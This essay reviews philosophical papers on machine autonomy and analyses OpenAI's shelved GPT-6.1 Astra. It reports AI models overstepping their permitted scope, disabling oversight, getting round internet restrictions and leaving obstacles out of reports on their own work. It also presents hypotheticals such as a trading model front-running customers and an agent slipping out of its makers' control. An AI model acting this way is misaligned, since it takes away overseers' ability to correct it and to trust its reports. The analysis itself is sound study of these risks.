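Adewumi and colleagues use a scale that Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that someone has set, one at level 2 can also adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 can develop its own objectives. They oppose level 3 systems only where responsible human oversight is missing.

Most of their 12 arguments support oversight at any level of autonomy. Biased training data, job losses, security holes and users' blind trust are problems even with systems that never form an objective. The paper even holds that level 2 autonomous weapons would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversaw them. It also cites an OECD count of reported AI incidents, which rose from below 100 to over 600 soon after the launch of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT at that time mainly answered one message after another,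 which puts it near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The rise probably had more to do with how many people were using AI, and how many journalists were writing about it, than with autonomy.

One argument does depend on level 3. If a system replaced the goal people gave it with one harmful to humanity, the result could be catastrophic. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that this can happen. But they describe the models in that study as trying to disable oversight when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. A model that disables oversight to achieve an assigned goal has chosen a dangerous subgoal, which is worrying, but it hasn't necessarily changed its final goal.

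They leave it to developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight requires in each case. This is sensible, since a hospital and an army need different arrangements. But it also makes the position hard to apply, because a company could claim to comply if an employee skims the logs once a month.

### From having reasons to respecting others

Hooker and Kim think that AI researchers have confused autonomy with independence. An independent machine acts without outside control, so a care robot might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. They argue that autonomy also requires rationality. A child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 because that is his autonomous choice has misunderstood what autonomy is.

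Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore can't be unethical.

The first step relies on a distinction between action and mere behaviour. Both have physical causes, but an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons. Holding your breath to stop hiccups is an action, while the hiccups themselves are mere behaviour. A machine could act in this sense if its behaviour had both kinds of explanation.

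Hooker and Kim use a version of Kant's self-legislation to get from coherence to ethics. If reasons justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren on routine trips to save time. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens and the siren would no longer save time, so the reason is self-defeating when everyone acts on it. A designer can't avoid this problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, each too specific to affect other drivers, because the real reason behind all the rules is still to save time.

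Respect for others needs a further argument. Suppose a machine interferes with your plans for certain reasons. You could conceivably have the same reasons to interfere with its plans. If those reasons justify its interference, they also justify yours, so the machine has endorsed interference with its own plans. Hooker and Kim call this a contradiction, because the machine is deciding not to do what it has decided to do.

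This step is doubtful. Suppose two delivery robots need the only working lift, and one blocks the other because it would otherwise be late. The first robot can admit that the other would have an equally good reason to block it, without deciding to be blocked or having to let the other try. Accepting that a rival's action would be justified is different from choosing for the rival to succeed. Hooker and Kim connect the two by treating every choice as a policy for everyone, as Kant did, but a machine could act on reasons without accepting that view of choice.

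The test also works better in the siren case than in the lift case. Widespread misuse of sirens makes them useless to everyone, but if every late robot pushed ahead, the strongest would still get the lift. The reasons of a machine much more powerful than people might therefore pass the test, even though people would most want the test to restrain such a machine.

Adewumi and colleagues object that humans are autonomous and still wage wars and discriminate. Hooker and Kim can answer that such people are failing to exercise their autonomy. But that answer makes the conclusion less reassuring, because a machine that harmed someone for incoherent reasons would not count as truly autonomous, and the victim would be no better off. To be safe, a machine would have to test its reasons every time and act on the result. Hooker and Kim call building such a machine extremely daunting, and they don't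 claim that anyone can or should do it.

Recent tests suggest that producing reasons and being guided by them are different abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes recognized that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have suspected it was in a simulation. Hooker and Kim could fairly say that these were bad reasons, but the model produced them easily.

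Their principle of respect binds people as well as machines. If a truly autonomous machine had an ethical plan, switching it off would interfere with that plan and so would be wrong. Hooker and Kim allow interference with informed consent, as when a patient accepts the risks of surgery, so people could switch the machine off only if it consented, which it could do in advance. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to overrule a machine whether or not it agrees, so the two papers disagree about human control as well as the definition of autonomy.

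### A servant that can't take orders

In *The paradox of autonomy*, Riegler doubts that people could give orders to a machine with its own goals. Riegler treats operational and subgoal autonomy as much the same and contrasts them with emerging autonomy. Personal robots need a lot of autonomy because people are harder to predict than the objects in a factory, so engineers have a reason to move from subgoal autonomy towards emerging autonomy.

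An engineer judges a robotic mower by its output, the cut grass, whereas an autonomous system such as an animal acts to control its input, what it senses. An animal drinks, for example, until it no longer feels thirsty. If a mower were organised like an animal, the order "cut the grass" would be one more disturbance to its senses. The order might trigger a change in the mower, but the mower's own structure would determine what the change was. Autonomy was supposed to make the robot serve people better, but it would make the robot impossible to instruct.

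"Impossible" seems too strong. A nurse with her own goals still follows instructions, because doing so serves some of those goals. Under Castelfranchi's account of goal adoption, a machine could do the same. People could then influence the machine by giving it reasons to cooperate, but they would depend on its goals staying compatible with theirs.

Riegler considers a similar way out, in which people might domesticate such machines as they domesticated horses. But Riegler cites Jared Diamond's finding that people succeeded with only 14 of 148 mammal species, since a suitable animal must be cheap to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily and accept a human as its leader. Riegler doesn't even count cats as domesticated, because they don't obey commands. A machine shares no ancestry with us and might meet none of these conditions. Engineers can,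 however, copy, test and discard designs much faster than anyone can breed horses. They would still need a reason to want a mower with independent goals, since an obedient one can do the same job.

### When people order a machine to be autonomous

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish misuse, in which people use a machine to do harm, from cases in which the machine acts in ways nobody directed. A few hypothetical cases show that this distinction is blurry.

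A trading firm tells a model to make money using only the funds it has been given. The model has access to customers' orders and profits by trading just ahead of them, which is illegal. Staff glance at its trades each day and don't notice. The firm was negligent, but nobody chose to break the law, and the model pursued only its assigned goal.

A gang asks an agent to plan a kidnapping in secret and show them the plan before acting. The agent decides the plan needs a rehearsal and has a stranger abducted without telling the gang. This is plainly misuse, but the gang didn't order that abduction. People might have praised the same secrecy and initiative if the task had been to organise a surprise party.

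A company could instruct an agent to choose its own goals. The agent might start with harmless ones, such as earning money and making itself more reliable, and consult its makers less and less until they no longer know how to give it an instruction. It would then be at level 3 with no real oversight, which is what Adewumi and colleagues warn against, even though it had done exactly what the company told it to do.

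The trading model has the least autonomy of the three but still does real damage, and a ban on machines with their own goals would not cover it. In the last case, such a ban would have to apply to the people who gave the instruction, since the agent never disobeyed anyone.

### What went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before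 a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles.

The model kept working on the task its user had set, and none of this suggests that it had a new final goal. It overstepped in the means it chose, so the fault lay in its subgoal autonomy, and in its operational autonomy when it carried on instead of asking. It would presumably be at level 1 or 2 on Zeigler's scale. A ban on machines that form their own objectives would not have stopped its release, but a requirement for oversight might have. The inaccurate reports are a separate fault and not a form of autonomy, but they undermine oversight because a supervisor can't correct an action that the agent has concealed.

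This diagnosis is provisional because the public evidence is mostly OpenAI's own account to the *Wall Street Journal*. It also shouldn't rest on the 20 September training run, in which an agent got round its internet restrictions, because Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that that run involved a different model.

Staying within scope is also hard to measure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its limits. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, completing an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs compared with 6.3%. The tests used different tasks, so both results may be right, but GPT-6 Astra's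 0% on OpenAI's test clearly didn't mean that it would respect its limits elsewhere.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model, which OpenAI released on 17 November, may propose a step and wait for confirmation when it is unclear what the user wants. OpenAI advises developers to specify which decisions belong to the user. Its suggested prompts let the model make reasonable assumptions if it can reverse them later, but tell it to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. These measures restrict the model's choice of steps and leave its goals to the user.

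The reporting problem has been harder to fix. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety findings that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
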